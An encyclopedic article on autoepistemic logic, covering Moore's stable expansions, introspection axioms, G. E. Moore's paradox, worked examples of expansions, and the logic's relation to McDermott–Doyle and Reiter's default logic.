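# Autoepistemic Logic and Formal Models of an Agent Knowing Its Own Ignorance

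## Reasoning from what one does not believe

Autoepistemic logic is a formal logic for an agent that reasons about its own beliefs and can draw conclusions from the fact that it does not believe something. Robert C. Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International, devised it in the early 1980s for artificial intelligence researchers who wanted programs to reason sensibly from incomplete information. Related theories, including Hector Levesque's logic of "only knowing" and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses's account of minimal knowledge, describe much the same agent. These theories all make the strong assumption that the agent has complete and accurate access to what it does and does not believe.

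Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, explains the idea through his reason for believing that he has no older brother. No parent ever remarked on the fact to him, and he did not piece it together from other evidence. He believes that if he had an older brother he would know about it, and he knows of none. Let p stand for "I have an older brother", and let Bp mean that the agent believes p. The sign ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if ... then". With belief in place of knowledge, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

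1. If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one: p → Bp.
2. I do not believe that I have an older brother: ¬Bp.
3. Therefore I do not have an older brother: ¬p.

B is the *belief operator*. Moore writes it as L, and writers who deal with knowledge use K. The same pattern of reasoning applies to anyone who relies on being well informed. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) give the example of a concert: if one were taking place, I would know about it, and I don't know of one.

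The step from the premises to the conclusion is ordinary logic, the same as inferring "it has not rained" from "if it had rained, the street would be wet" and "the street is not wet". The unusual part is the second premise, that Moore lacks the belief that he has an older brother. He got this premise by inspecting his own beliefs, so it holds only while those beliefs stay as they are.

Suppose a parent now tells him about an older brother who grew up in another family. He adds p to his beliefs. When he inspects them again he finds p there, so Bp is true. Adding p as a premise has therefore removed premise 2 and the conclusion that depended on it.

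Reasoning with this property is *nonmonotonic*. In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, McDermott and Doyle define nonmonotonic logics as those in which "the introduction of new axioms can invalidate old theorems". This cannot happen in standard logic, where a conclusion is a *logical consequence* of some premises if it is true in every case in which all the premises are true. A new premise can only rule out cases, so a conclusion that was true in all the old cases is still true in the ones that remain.

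Moore distinguished his example from *default reasoning*, which is nonmonotonic for a different reason. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will normally assume that Tweety can fly, and will withdraw the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The assumption rests on a belief something like "most birds can fly", which gives a good reason for the conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. In Moore's parallel example about brothers, a man reasons that most MIT graduates are eldest sons, that he is an MIT graduate, and that he is therefore probably an eldest son. His premises could all be true even if he had an older brother.

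The autoepistemic argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. If Moore would believe in any older brother he had, and does not believe in one, then he has none. So if he discovers that he has an older brother, premise 1 must have been false before he found out, whether or not he was justified in accepting it. Premise 1 becomes true once he finds out, since he then has a brother and believes it. The formula p → Bp has stayed the same, but the beliefs that B refers to have changed. Moore takes this point from an unpublished 1980 note by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and compares B with words like "I", "here" and "now". "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

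### Beliefs as sets of worlds

An exact treatment needs a language and a definition of truth for it. The language starts from *atoms*, simple statements such as p and q, and combines them with ¬, →, "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and the belief operator B. An *objective formula*, such as p ∨ q, contains no belief operator and is about the world. In a *subjective formula*, such as ¬Bp or B(p ∨ q), every atom lies within a belief operator, so the formula is only about what the agent believes. Premise 1 of the brother argument, p → Bp, is neither, because p is about the world and Bp is about the agent. This combination lets an agent infer a fact about its family from its own beliefs.

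A *possible world* is a way things could be, which here means a choice of true or false for each atom. Two atoms give four worlds:

| World | p | q | p ∨ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | false | true |
| w3 | false | true | true |
| w4 | false | false | false |

The agent's *epistemic state*, W, is the set of worlds that its beliefs leave open. Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, evaluate a formula at a pair (W, w), where w is the actual world. An atom is true at the pair if it is true in w, and the connectives work as usual. The formula Bα, which means that the agent believes α, is true at (W, w) if α is true at (W, w′) for every world w′ in W.

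An agent that has learned only that p or q is true rules out w4 and keeps w1, w2 and w3. It believes the disjunction because the disjunction is true in all three. It does not believe p, which is false in w3, or q, which is false in w2.

When the agent learns that p is false, it drops w1 and w2, leaving only w3, and comes to believe q. Its objective beliefs only grow, since anything true in all three worlds is true in w3. But it loses the subjective belief ¬Bq, which was true before and is now false. The reasoning is nonmonotonic because new information makes some statements about the agent's ignorance false, and the agent loses every conclusion that depended on them.

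In this picture, an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, however remote, because any formula true in every world where those beliefs are true is true throughout W. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, considers this "logical omniscience" the main philosophical problem for the approach, since people lack the resources to work out everything that follows from what they believe.

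### Introspection

An agent that reasons from its own ignorance has to notice that ignorance. Two axioms express the ability, where φ stands for any formula:

- *Positive introspection*, Bφ → BBφ. If the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- *Negative introspection*, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ.

Logicians call the two introspection principles axioms 4 and 5, for historical reasons. Both hold automatically in the semantics above, because the truth of a subjective formula depends only on W, which stays the same whichever world is being checked. For the p-or-q agent, Bp is false because W contains w3, where p is false. Bp is false even when evaluated at w1, where p is true, because the definition still requires checking every world in W, including w3. The same holds at w2 and w3. So ¬Bp is true in every world of W, which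 is the condition for B¬Bp.

A system of epistemic logic consists of axioms and rules of inference. The three systems relevant here all contain propositional logic, both introspection axioms, and the axiom K, under which an agent that believes φ and φ → ψ also believes ψ. They also share a rule that the agent believes anything provable. They differ in how much error they allow in the agent's beliefs.

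| System | What it adds | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|
| K45 | Only K and the two introspection axioms | None |
| KD45 | Axiom D, ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ): the agent never believes a formula and its negation | W contains at least one world |
| S5 | Axiom T, Bφ → φ: whatever the agent believes is true | W contains the actual world |

If W is empty, every formula is true "in all worlds of W" because there is no counterexample, so the agent believes everything, including contradictions. K45 permits this and KD45 forbids it. If W is not empty but leaves out the actual world, the agent is consistent but may be mistaken. The p-or-q agent is in this position if the actual world is w4. S5 excludes this case by requiring W to contain the actual world, and it includes D because such a set cannot be empty. For this reason S5 usually serves as a logic of knowledge and KD45 as a logic of belief, a convention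 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces to the standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi and to many others. Whether the introspection axioms are true of any actual agent is disputed.

The notation also removes an ambiguity in English. "I don't believe that I have an older brother" usually means that I think I have none, which is *disbelief*, B¬p. Premise 2 is only ¬Bp, which is weaker because it is also true of someone who has no idea. An agent is *ignorant whether* p when it believes neither p nor its negation: ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p. The p-or-q agent is ignorant whether p and whether q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example. Zoe cannot see her yard, but she can hear, and any hen there would cluck all the time while any dog would never bark. She hears clucking, so she knows that there is a hen, but she is ignorant whether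 there is a dog.

The brother argument turns an absence of belief into disbelief, and the worlds in W show how premise 1 makes this possible. Suppose an agent with consistent beliefs believes p → Bp. If p is true in even one world of W, then Bp is true there too, so p is true in every world of W. Otherwise p is true in none of them. The agent therefore believes p or believes ¬p, and cannot be ignorant of whether p is true. Premise 1 alone does not settle which of the two the agent should believe, but someone who has heard nothing of a brother clearly has no grounds for believing in one. Moore's notion of a stable expansion makes this idea of having grounds for a belief precise.

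The philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Robert Moore of autoepistemic logic) observed that nobody can coherently assert "p, but I do not believe p", even though the sentence can be true. For the p-or-q agent, it is true whenever the actual world is w1 or w2. The agent still cannot believe it, unless W is empty. To believe p ∧ ¬Bp, the agent would need p to be true in every world of W, but then Bp would be true, and ¬Bp false, in all of them. Robert Moore uses the puzzle to explain why a system that reasons about its own beliefs faces problems that do not arise when it reasons about someone else's, since it can sensibly think "p, but he does not believe p".

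### Origins

Medieval logicians already debated principles of knowledge, but the modern formal study dates from a 1951 work by Georg Henrik von Wright and, above all, from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds. Hintikka's logic describes an agent from outside. Someone who assumes ¬Bp (the agent does not believe p) can derive further facts about the agent, but no rule derives ¬Bp merely from the absence of p among the agent's premises, so the logic is monotonic.

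Researchers in artificial intelligence began systematic work on such rules around 1980, under the influence of John McCarthy, according to the survey article *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. The pioneers included Raymond Reiter, as well as Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, who worked together. Reiter developed a logic of defaults, though Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that he first translated each default into an autoepistemic statement and then formalised that statement. McDermott and Doyle added to ordinary logic an operator M, meaning "it is consistent that", and a rule that Mp holds whenever ¬p is not derivable. They could then state, for example, that a bird flies if it is consistent that it flies.

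McDermott and Doyle noticed a defect in their first system. A theory could contain both Mp and ¬p, so that p was false and yet consistent with everything in the theory. McDermott tried to repair this in 1982 by building on standard modal logics, but the most plausible version, based on S5, turned out to be monotonic. Moore argued that they had formalised reasoning about one's own beliefs and mistaken it for default reasoning. On that reading, the agent in the first system always knew what it did not believe, but was not guaranteed to know what it did believe.

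Moore set out his replacement in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983), a technical note written in June of that year that expanded a paper for the August conference in Karlsruhe. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article under the same title (1985). His first definition of truth was impractical because a model had to include a possibly infinite list of every formula the agent believed. Moore therefore introduced sets of worlds, like W above, in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (1984). With finitely many atoms there are finitely many worlds, so one can find which states of belief a set of premises allows by checking each candidate.

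## Moore's autoepistemic logic and its stable expansions

Moore requires an ideally rational agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about its own beliefs, to fit together and to be supported by its premises. He took the conditions for beliefs to fit together from Stalnaker.

### Stable sets

Let E be the set of all formulas that an agent believes, including formulas about its own beliefs. Stalnaker proposed three conditions on E in 1980, and called a set that meets them *stable*. Marek and Truszczyński, in *Modal logic for default reasoning*, state them in this form:

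- *Closure.* E contains every formula that follows from its members by propositional logic.
- *Positive introspection.* If φ is in E, then Bφ is in E.
- *Negative introspection.* If φ is not in E, then ¬Bφ is in E.

Closure treats Bφ as an atom. An agent that believes Bp and Bp → q therefore believes q, but only the introspection conditions connect Bp to p.

Negative introspection is stronger here than the axiom of the same name. The axiom ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ yields B¬Bφ only once ¬Bφ is available, whereas the condition on E puts ¬Bφ in E whenever φ is not in E. Hintikka's logic did not have this step from the absence of φ to a belief about that absence.

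The set of all formulas is stable, since it meets every condition trivially. In a *consistent* stable set, what the agent believes about its beliefs matches those beliefs exactly:

- Bφ is in E exactly when φ is in E.
- ¬Bφ is in E exactly when φ is not in E.

If E is consistent, Bφ is in E exactly when φ is, and ¬Bφ is in E exactly when φ is not. The introspection conditions give one direction of each equivalence. For the other direction, suppose that Bφ is in E but φ is not. Negative introspection then puts ¬Bφ in E, which contradicts Bφ. If instead ¬Bφ and φ are both in E, positive introspection adds Bφ, and the same contradiction follows. So the agent is never wrong about what it believes and has an answer to every question "do I believe φ?", which makes precise the assumption that it has complete and accurate access to its own beliefs.

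The agent also believes Bφ → φ for every φ. If φ is in E, the implication follows from φ. If φ is not in E, then ¬Bφ is in E, and the implication follows from ¬Bφ. The lecture slides *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) use arguments of this kind to show that a stable set contains every instance of the S5 axioms. The agent thinks itself infallible, although its beliefs about the world may be false. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, calls such an agent "conceited", a term from the logician Raymond Smullyan, and objects that a fallible agent ought to be aware that it is fallible.

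#### The objective beliefs fix all the rest

A stable set is infinite, because whenever it contains P it also contains BP. Moore proved that its objective formulas determine everything else in it. The proof takes two consistent stable sets with the same objective formulas and shows that they agree on formulas with one layer of B, then two layers, and so on. Marek, in *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic*, showed how to build the whole set from its objective part.

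1. Propositional logic can turn any formula into a conjunction of clauses without adding layers of B. Each clause has the form G ∨ BH ∨ ¬BH′ ∨ ..., where G is objective and the other parts are beliefs or denials of belief. Since E contains a conjunction exactly when it contains each conjunct, it is enough to consider clauses.
2. For every H, E contains either BH or ¬BH, depending on whether H is in E. If E contains any of the belief parts of the clause, it contains the clause, by closure.
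3. Otherwise E contains the negation of every belief part. Striking those parts out leaves G, so E contains the clause exactly when it contains G.
4. The formulas H inside the belief parts have fewer layers of B than the clause. Two stable sets that agree on all formulas with up to n layers therefore agree on every clause with n + 1 layers. They agree on formulas with no layers by assumption, so they agree on all formulas.

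The p-or-q agent of the previous section is an example. Its objective beliefs are p ∨ q and what follows from it. The agent does not believe p → Bp, that is, that it would believe p if p were true. This formula is equivalent to the clause ¬p ∨ Bp. Since the agent does not believe p, E contains ¬Bp, so E contains the clause only if it contains ¬p, which it does not. Marek's algorithm for testing whether a formula belongs to a stable set works in the same way, settling the smaller formulas inside each B first.

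Marek also proved that every consistent and logically closed set of objective formulas is the objective part of exactly one stable set. An agent can thus hold any consistent view of the world, and that view determines what it believes about its own beliefs. With two atoms, there are four worlds and sixteen possible sets W. The fifteen non-empty ones correspond to the consistent stable sets, and the empty one corresponds to the set of all formulas.

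The logic described so far is propositional. When Marek extended it to statements about "every" and "some" object, he added strong conditions. Under one of them, the agent can believe that something has a property only if it can name an object it believes has that property. The agent therefore cannot know that somebody took the money without knowing who, which is a common kind of ignorance.

#### Learning costs a belief

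No consistent stable set properly contains another stable set, a result Marek credits to Halpern and Moses. Suppose a consistent stable set E₂ contains every formula in a stable set E₁ and some formula φ not in E₁. Then ¬Bφ is in E₁ by negative introspection, and therefore in E₂. But Bφ is also in E₂ by positive introspection, so E₂ is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

An agent that comes to believe φ therefore always gives up at least one belief, ¬Bφ. The p-or-q agent, for example, gave up ¬Bq. This also means that one cannot tell which of two agents believes more by checking whether one belief set contains the other. Marek and Truszczyński compare only the objective parts, which can gain formulas without losing any.

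### G. E. Moore's paradox

The previous section used worlds to show that no consistent agent can believe "p, and I do not believe p". The stability conditions give a shorter proof. If a stable set contains p ∧ ¬Bp, then it contains p and ¬Bp by closure. Since it contains p, it also contains Bp by positive introspection, so it is inconsistent.

Rieger calls this sentence the *omissive* form of the paradox, because the agent omits to believe something true. In the *commissive* form, "p, and I believe that p is false", the agent is committed to an error. A consistent stable set cannot contain p ∧ B¬p either, because a consistent stable set that contains B¬p also contains ¬p, so the agent would believe both p and ¬p.

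The better diagnosis of the fault in such a belief, which Rieger finds in earlier philosophers, is that the sentence can be true but not if one believes it. Anyone who believes the omissive form believes p, which makes its second half false. The believer must therefore have at least one false belief, and one can recognize the mistake without any facts about the world. Rieger is not satisfied with blaming poor introspection, because that looks more like poor eyesight than irrationality.

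Rieger then looked for the weakest principle that rules out both forms when added to KD, the logic of an agent with consistent, logically closed beliefs and no introspective powers. The principle is B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, which says that if the agent believes it lacks a belief, it does lack it. Positive introspection is also sufficient, though stronger than necessary. Negative introspection is not sufficient, because an agent that notices every gap in its beliefs can still believe "p, and I do not believe p" if it fails to notice that it believes p. The problem with McDermott and Doyle's first logic was this same failure to notice beliefs.

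### Stable expansions

Stability concerns only how beliefs fit together. If an agent's only premise is p and its language has only the atoms p and q, three consistent stable sets contain p. They correspond to W = {w1, w2}, W = {w1} and W = {w2}, where p is true in both worlds and q is true only in w1. The agent with W = {w1} believes q and the agent with W = {w2} believes ¬q, though p supports neither belief.

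To exclude such beliefs, Moore required E to satisfy an equation. Let A be the set of premises, and let Cn(X) be the set of all propositional consequences of X. A *stable expansion* of A is a set E for which

E = Cn(A ∪ {Bφ : φ is in E} ∪ {¬Bφ : φ is not in E}).

The right-hand side combines the premises with a complete and accurate report of what E does and does not contain. E must contain everything that follows from this combination, which makes it stable. It must also contain nothing else, so that the agent believes nothing without support.

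With the premise p, the set from {w1} is not a stable expansion. Its statements about its own beliefs include Bq, but the logic treats Bq as an unanalysed statement, so q does not follow from Bq and p. The set from {w1, w2} is a stable expansion. If the premises had included Bq → q, belief in q could have supported itself, a possibility that has troubled writers on the logic ever since.

The definition has an equivalent form in terms of worlds, at least when the atoms are finite in number:

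W = {w : every premise in A is true at (W, w)}.

A set of worlds W determines which statements of the form Bφ are true. W is an expansion if, with those truth values fixed, the premises hold in exactly the worlds in W.

The two forms agree because the formulas Bφ for φ in E, and ¬Bφ for φ not in E, give every Bφ the truth value it has in W. Once these values are fixed, each premise is a condition on the atoms alone. The objective formulas on the right of Moore's equation are then those true in every world that meets these conditions. They match the objective formulas in E exactly when those worlds make up W, and the objective formulas in E determine the rest of E.

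If the premises do not contain B, its interpretation does not affect which worlds satisfy them. They therefore have exactly one expansion, in which W is the set of all worlds that satisfy the premises.

#### Why a fixed point

E occurs on both sides of Moore's equation, so a solution is a *fixed point*, a set that the operation on the right maps to itself. Deriving beliefs one at a time from the premises, as in an ordinary proof, would be simpler. This would work for positive introspection, since one could write down Bφ as soon as one had derived φ.

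Negative introspection causes the trouble. One can add ¬Bφ only after establishing that φ will never be derived, but adding ¬Bφ may lead to new conclusions, including φ itself. For example, neither p nor q initially follows from the premises ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p. Adding both ¬Bp and ¬Bq yields q and p, which refutes both additions. These premises still have satisfactory belief sets, as the check below shows.

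Moore's equation avoids the difficulty by starting with a complete proposal for E. Marek and Truszczyński describe it as proof within a context. One supposes that E is the agent's whole set of beliefs, derives by ordinary logic everything that follows from the premises and the facts about what E does and does not contain, and accepts E only if the result is exactly E.

#### Soundness and completeness

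The equation uses derivation, but Moore also defined truth for an agent's beliefs without it. An interpretation assigns true or false to each atom, as a world does, and makes Bφ true exactly when φ is in E.

He then used two notions from ordinary logic. E is *sound* with respect to the premises if every interpretation that makes the premises true also makes every formula in E true. E is *complete* if it contains every formula that is true in all those interpretations.

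The unwarranted set from {w1} is stable but not sound, since the premise p is true in w2 and the belief q is false there. If an agent believes only p and its propositional consequences, its beliefs are sound but not complete, because Bp is true of this agent in every interpretation and the agent does not believe Bp.

Moore proved that the stable expansions are exactly the sets that are sound and complete with respect to the premises. The proof uses the fact that, in propositional logic, a formula can be derived from a set of formulas exactly when it is true in every assignment that satisfies the set. The assignments that satisfy the premises and the formulas stating what E does and does not contain are the autoepistemic interpretations of E in which the premises are true.

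The result shows how a conclusion drawn from ignorance can be as secure as one drawn from evidence. If an agent's premises are true and its beliefs form a stable expansion of them, then all its beliefs are true, including any that depend on its not believing something else.

### The repair to McDermott and Doyle's logic

McDermott and Doyle had also used a fixed-point equation. Marek and Truszczyński set theirs beside Moore's, and in the notation used here it is

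E = Cn(A ∪ {¬Bφ : φ is not in E}).

The statements Bφ for the formulas in E are missing, and this is the gap that Moore diagnosed in their first system.

The gap explains how a theory could contain both Mp and ¬p. Since Mp amounts to ¬B¬p, the two together mean "p is false, and I do not believe that p is false", which is G. E. Moore's sentence with ¬p in place of p. In McDermott and Doyle's equation, ¬p never leads to B¬p, so a consistent agent can hold both. In Robert Moore's equation, ¬p leads to B¬p, which contradicts ¬B¬p, so the pair has no consistent expansion.

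McDermott's own repair kept the equation but strengthened the logic behind Cn, and it could have succeeded with a different logic. Marek and Truszczyński report a later theorem by Grigori Shvarts that the consistent expansions in Moore's sense are exactly the consistent solutions of McDermott and Doyle's equation when K45 replaces propositional logic.

1. Since φ is in E, ¬Bφ is not. The equation therefore supplies ¬B¬Bφ.
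2. Axiom 5 is ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. Read in reverse, it says that ¬B¬Bφ implies Bφ.
3. So Bφ follows, which is the statement that McDermott and Doyle had left out.

S5, the version that McDermott studied most closely, also has the axiom Bφ → φ. With this extra step, every φ in E follows from the fact that E does not contain ¬Bφ. Any consistent stable set that contains the premises then solves the equation, however arbitrary its other beliefs. The solutions share only the conclusions that follow from the premises in ordinary S5, which is why the logic turned out to be monotonic. *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* gives K45 as the strongest modal logic that can be used in the definition of an expansion.

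### Three theories, checked by hand

The older-brother premise, b → Bb, has one atom, so there are two worlds, one where b is true and one where b is false. This gives four candidates for W.

| Candidate W | Bb | Worlds where b → Bb is true | Same as W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both worlds | false | only the ¬b world | no |
| only the b world | true | both worlds | no |
| only the ¬b world | false | only the ¬b world | **yes** |
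| no worlds | true | both worlds | no |

In the only expansion, the agent believes ¬b. The first row shows that an agent with this premise cannot stay undecided about b. If the agent believes it has a brother, the premise is true whether or not b is, so it gives no support for b, and the agent has no other basis for the belief.

Now take ¬Bp → p, "if I do not believe p, then p is true".

| Candidate W | Bp | Worlds where ¬Bp → p is true | Same as W? |
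|---|---|---|---|
| both worlds | false | only the p world | no |
| only the p world | true | both worlds | no |
| only the ¬p world | false | only the p world | no |
| no worlds | true | both worlds | no |

No candidate passes, so the theory has no expansion, not even the inconsistent one.

The premises ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p contain two atoms, so there are four worlds and sixteen candidate sets W. As before, p and q are both true in w1, only p is true in w2, only q is true in w3, and neither is true in w4. The candidates can be tested in groups, because W affects the premises only by making Bp and Bq true or false.

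| Bp | Bq | Candidates W | Worlds where both premises are true | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | {w1} and the empty set | all four | none |
| true | false | {w2} and {w1, w2} | w1, w2 | {w1, w2} |
| false | true | {w3} and {w1, w3} | w1, w3 | {w1, w3} |
| false | false | the other ten | w1 | none |

With W = {w1, w2}, the agent believes p and is ignorant whether q. With W = {w1, w3}, it believes q and is ignorant whether p. In each case, the agent holds one belief because it lacks the other. The ten candidates in the last row fail because an agent that believes neither p nor q would have reason to believe both.

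### When there is no expansion, or more than one

A theory can be consistent and still have no stable expansion. One example is the single premise ¬Bp → p, which is equivalent to p ∨ Bp and is true in many situations. Suppose that all a restaurant manager knows about the health inspector is that he comes on any day when she doesn't expect him. Let p be "he is coming today". If she doesn't expect him, she can infer that he is coming, and so she expects him. But once she expects him, her premise no longer gives her a reason to. Any set of beliefs she could hold therefore either omits a conclusion she can draw or includes one she can't justify.

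So no set of beliefs can both include her premise and meet the demands on an ideal reasoner. A less reflective manager would have no difficulty, since she could expect the inspector without asking why, or fail to notice what followed from not expecting him. The difficulty would also disappear if somebody told her that he was coming, because p would then be a premise and there would be exactly one expansion, in which she believes p.

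When a set of premises has several stable expansions, it supports more than one complete set of beliefs and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose an office assistant believes that if he has no grounds for thinking Ann is chairing the meeting, then Ben is, and that if he has no grounds for thinking Ben is, then Ann is. He can rationally settle on either Ann or Ben.

It is then unclear which conclusions follow from the theory. Milnikel, in *A Sequent Calculus for Skeptical Reasoning in Autoepistemic Logic*, gives the two usual answers. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one expansion, and a *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what belongs to all of them. If the assistant reasons credulously, he may conclude that Ann is chairing and also that Ben is, but if he reasons skeptically, he may conclude only that one or the other is.

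The skeptical answer cautiously describes the possible positions, but the assistant could not hold it himself. If all he believed about the world were p ∨ q, his W would be {w1, w2, w3}, which is one of the ten failures in the last row of the table. He would not believe that Ann is chairing, so he would have to conclude that Ben is.

When a premise has no expansions, as with the manager's, the skeptical standard gives no useful advice. Every formula belongs to all the expansions, because there are none for it to be missing from. The manager therefore skeptically believes everything, including both that the inspector is coming and that he isn't. Milnikel notes that logicians generally accept this consequence rather than treat the set of conclusions as empty.

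A new premise can also eliminate an expansion without adding any fact. If the assistant also accepts the manager's premise, ¬Bp → p, with p now meaning that Ann is chairing, he loses the expansion in which he believes only that Ben is chairing, because not believing that Ann is chairing now gives him reason to believe it. The expansion in which he believes that Ann is chairing remains, because the new premise is true there and has no effect. The assistant is therefore left with exactly one rational belief state, whereas the same premise leaves the manager with none.

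Both problems come from circular premises. In the manager's case, p depends on p not being believed, and in the assistant's case, p and q each depend on the other not being believed. Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* showed that any consistent theory without such circles has exactly one expansion. Gelfond called a theory *stratified* if its premises can be arranged in layers so that a premise refers to a belief about an atom only when lower layers have completely settled that atom.

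In a simple example, the agent's only premise is ¬Bp → q. Nothing in this theory can support p, so the agent can conclude that it does not believe p and then infer q. If p is added as a premise, the agent believes p and no longer has a reason to infer q. Step-by-step derivation works here because no later conclusion can overturn an earlier finding that the agent lacks a belief.

Stratification is sufficient for a single expansion but not necessary. The older-brother premise has exactly one expansion, even though it does not fit Gelfond's format. It rules out a combination of facts and beliefs and never has an atom as its conclusion.

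### Guess and check

Testing every W quickly becomes impractical, since three atoms already give eight worlds and therefore 256 candidates. But the table for the assistant's premises needed only four rows, one for each way of assigning truth values to Bp and Bq. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) describes a general procedure of this kind, due to Ilkka Niemelä.

1. List every formula of the form Bφ that occurs anywhere in the premises.
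2. Guess whether each one is true or false.
3. Add the guesses to the premises, writing Bφ for a guess of true and ¬Bφ for a guess of false.
4. For each φ on the list, check whether it follows by propositional logic. The guess passes if φ follows wherever the guess was Bφ, and does not follow wherever the guess was ¬Bφ.

Niemelä proved that the guesses that pass correspond one-to-one with the stable expansions. The list can be so short because beliefs that the premises never mention don't affect what follows about the world. The objective conclusions then determine every other belief in the set.

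Thomas and Vollmer's example adds a third premise to the assistant's two. In the notation used here, the theory is

- ¬Bp → q
- ¬Bq → p
- B(p ∨ q) → r

Let r be "the meeting has a chair, so I can send out the agenda". The premises mention three beliefs, Bp, Bq and B(p ∨ q), so there are eight guesses about which of them the agent holds.

| Bp | Bq | B(p ∨ q) | Objective conclusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
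| true | true | true | r | fails: p does not follow |
| true | true | false | none | fails: p does not follow |
| true | false | true | p, r | **passes** |
| true | false | false | p | fails: p ∨ q follows |
| false | true | true | q, r | **passes** |
| false | true | false | q | fails: p ∨ q follows |
| false | false | true | p, q, r | fails: p follows |
| false | false | false | p, q | fails: p follows |

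In the third row, the guess is Bp, ¬Bq and B(p ∨ q). The premise ¬Bq → p then gives p, and B(p ∨ q) gives r. Nothing gives q, because the only premise that leads to q requires ¬Bp. So p follows, p ∨ q follows from p, and q does not follow, all as guessed.

The fourth row differs only in the guess that the agent does not believe p ∨ q. This guess fails because p still follows, and p ∨ q follows from p, so the agent would fail to believe a consequence of its own beliefs.

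The theory therefore has two expansions, one in which the assistant believes p and r and another in which he believes q and r. He has no basis for choosing between Ann and Ben, but r is in both expansions, so even a skeptical reasoner can conclude that the agenda may go out.

Only eight guesses were needed, compared with 256 candidates in a search through sets of worlds. But each additional belief mentioned in the premises doubles the number of guesses, and each guess requires several entailment tests.

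## Beliefs that support only themselves

Moore wrote his equation to exclude beliefs that the premises do not support, and it succeeds when the premises do not contain the belief operator B. But the equation treats the agent's statements about its own beliefs as additional premises. If the original premises include Bp → p ("if I believe p, then p is true"), the belief in p can support itself.

The simplest such premise is Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p is true". It is the converse of the older-brother premise, but the same check gives a different result.

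| Candidate W | Bp | Worlds where Bp → p is true | Same as W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both worlds | false | both worlds | **yes** |
| only the p world | true | only the p world | **yes** |
| only the ¬p world | false | both worlds | no |
| no worlds | true | only the p world | no |

In the first expansion, the agent does not know whether p is true. In the second, it believes p, and its only reasons are the premise and its own belief that p. Marek and Truszczyński describe this as the agent choosing to assume Bp and then deriving p from it, which makes the assumption correct.

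The agent can get into this position without learning anything. With no premises, its only expansion leaves both worlds open, and in that expansion it already believes Bp → p, because a stable set contains every formula of this form. If the agent treats that belief as a premise, a second expansion appears. If it also treats B¬p → ¬p as a premise, all four candidates in the table are expansions, including the one in which it believes everything.

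*Groundedness* requires the premises to support the agent's beliefs, so that no belief rests only on itself. The second expansion fails this requirement because the agent has no reason to believe p except that it already believes it. The expansion still has the soundness that Moore proved, since p is true if the agent believes it and the premise is true.

The sentence "This sentence is true" has a similar defect. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false without contradiction, and no fact about the world decides between the two. Denecker and colleagues call it the "truth sayer" and compare it with Bp → p. They compare the restaurant manager's premise, ¬Bp → p, with the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth leaves the truth sayer undetermined. Denecker and colleagues think that Bp → p is easier to settle, at least if Bp means that p follows from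 the premises. Nothing in the premise proves p, so Bp should be false.

### Reiter's rules and Konolige's translation

In Reiter's *default logic*, published in 1980, an agent has some facts and some rules of the form

α : Mβ / γ.

In Reiter's default logic, a rule lets the agent conclude γ if it has derived α and if β is consistent with its beliefs. For example, the agent might conclude that Tweety flies if it has derived that Tweety is a bird and nothing it believes rules out that Tweety flies. Reiter calls an acceptable final set of beliefs an *extension*. The agent checks β against the finished extension, because a later conclusion could contradict β. But it has to derive α before applying the rule, from the facts and the rules it has already applied, so a belief can never support itself.

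Konolige (1987), in *On the Relation Between Default Theories and Autoepistemic Logic*, translated these rules into belief formulas and claimed that the two logics were formally equivalent. Since β is consistent with an agent's beliefs exactly when the agent does not believe ¬β, the rule becomes

Bα ∧ ¬B¬β → γ.

Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, attributed the similarity between the two logics to the indexical elements in both, which Moore had compared with words like "I" and "now".

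Konolige's translation fails for the default rule p : Mq / p, which lets the agent conclude p if it has already derived p and q is consistent. In default logic this rule does nothing, so the only extension contains just the logical truths. Its translation, Bp ∧ ¬B¬q → p, has two expansions. One matches the extension. In the other, W = {w1, w2}, and the agent's only reason for believing p is that it believes p.

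Rules without an α don't have this problem. Their translations have only denials of belief on the left, so the agent can never use a belief as its own premise. The problem arises when a rule requires the agent to have derived α, because the translation replaces "has derived α" with "believes α".

Konolige responded by accepting only *strongly grounded* expansions. After a correction in 1989, these match Reiter's extensions, but Marek and Truszczyński object that they depend on how the premises are written. For example, the single premise p is equivalent in ordinary logic to the pair Bp → p and ¬Bp → p, since one of Bp and ¬Bp must be true. But only the single premise has a strongly grounded expansion.

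Marek and Truszczyński instead let the agent assume ¬Bφ for any φ it does not believe, but let it assert Bφ only after deriving φ. This excludes the self-supported expansion of Bp → p, and the pair of premises gives the same result as p. Their *iterative* expansions also correspond exactly to Reiter's extensions, under a different translation from Konolige's.

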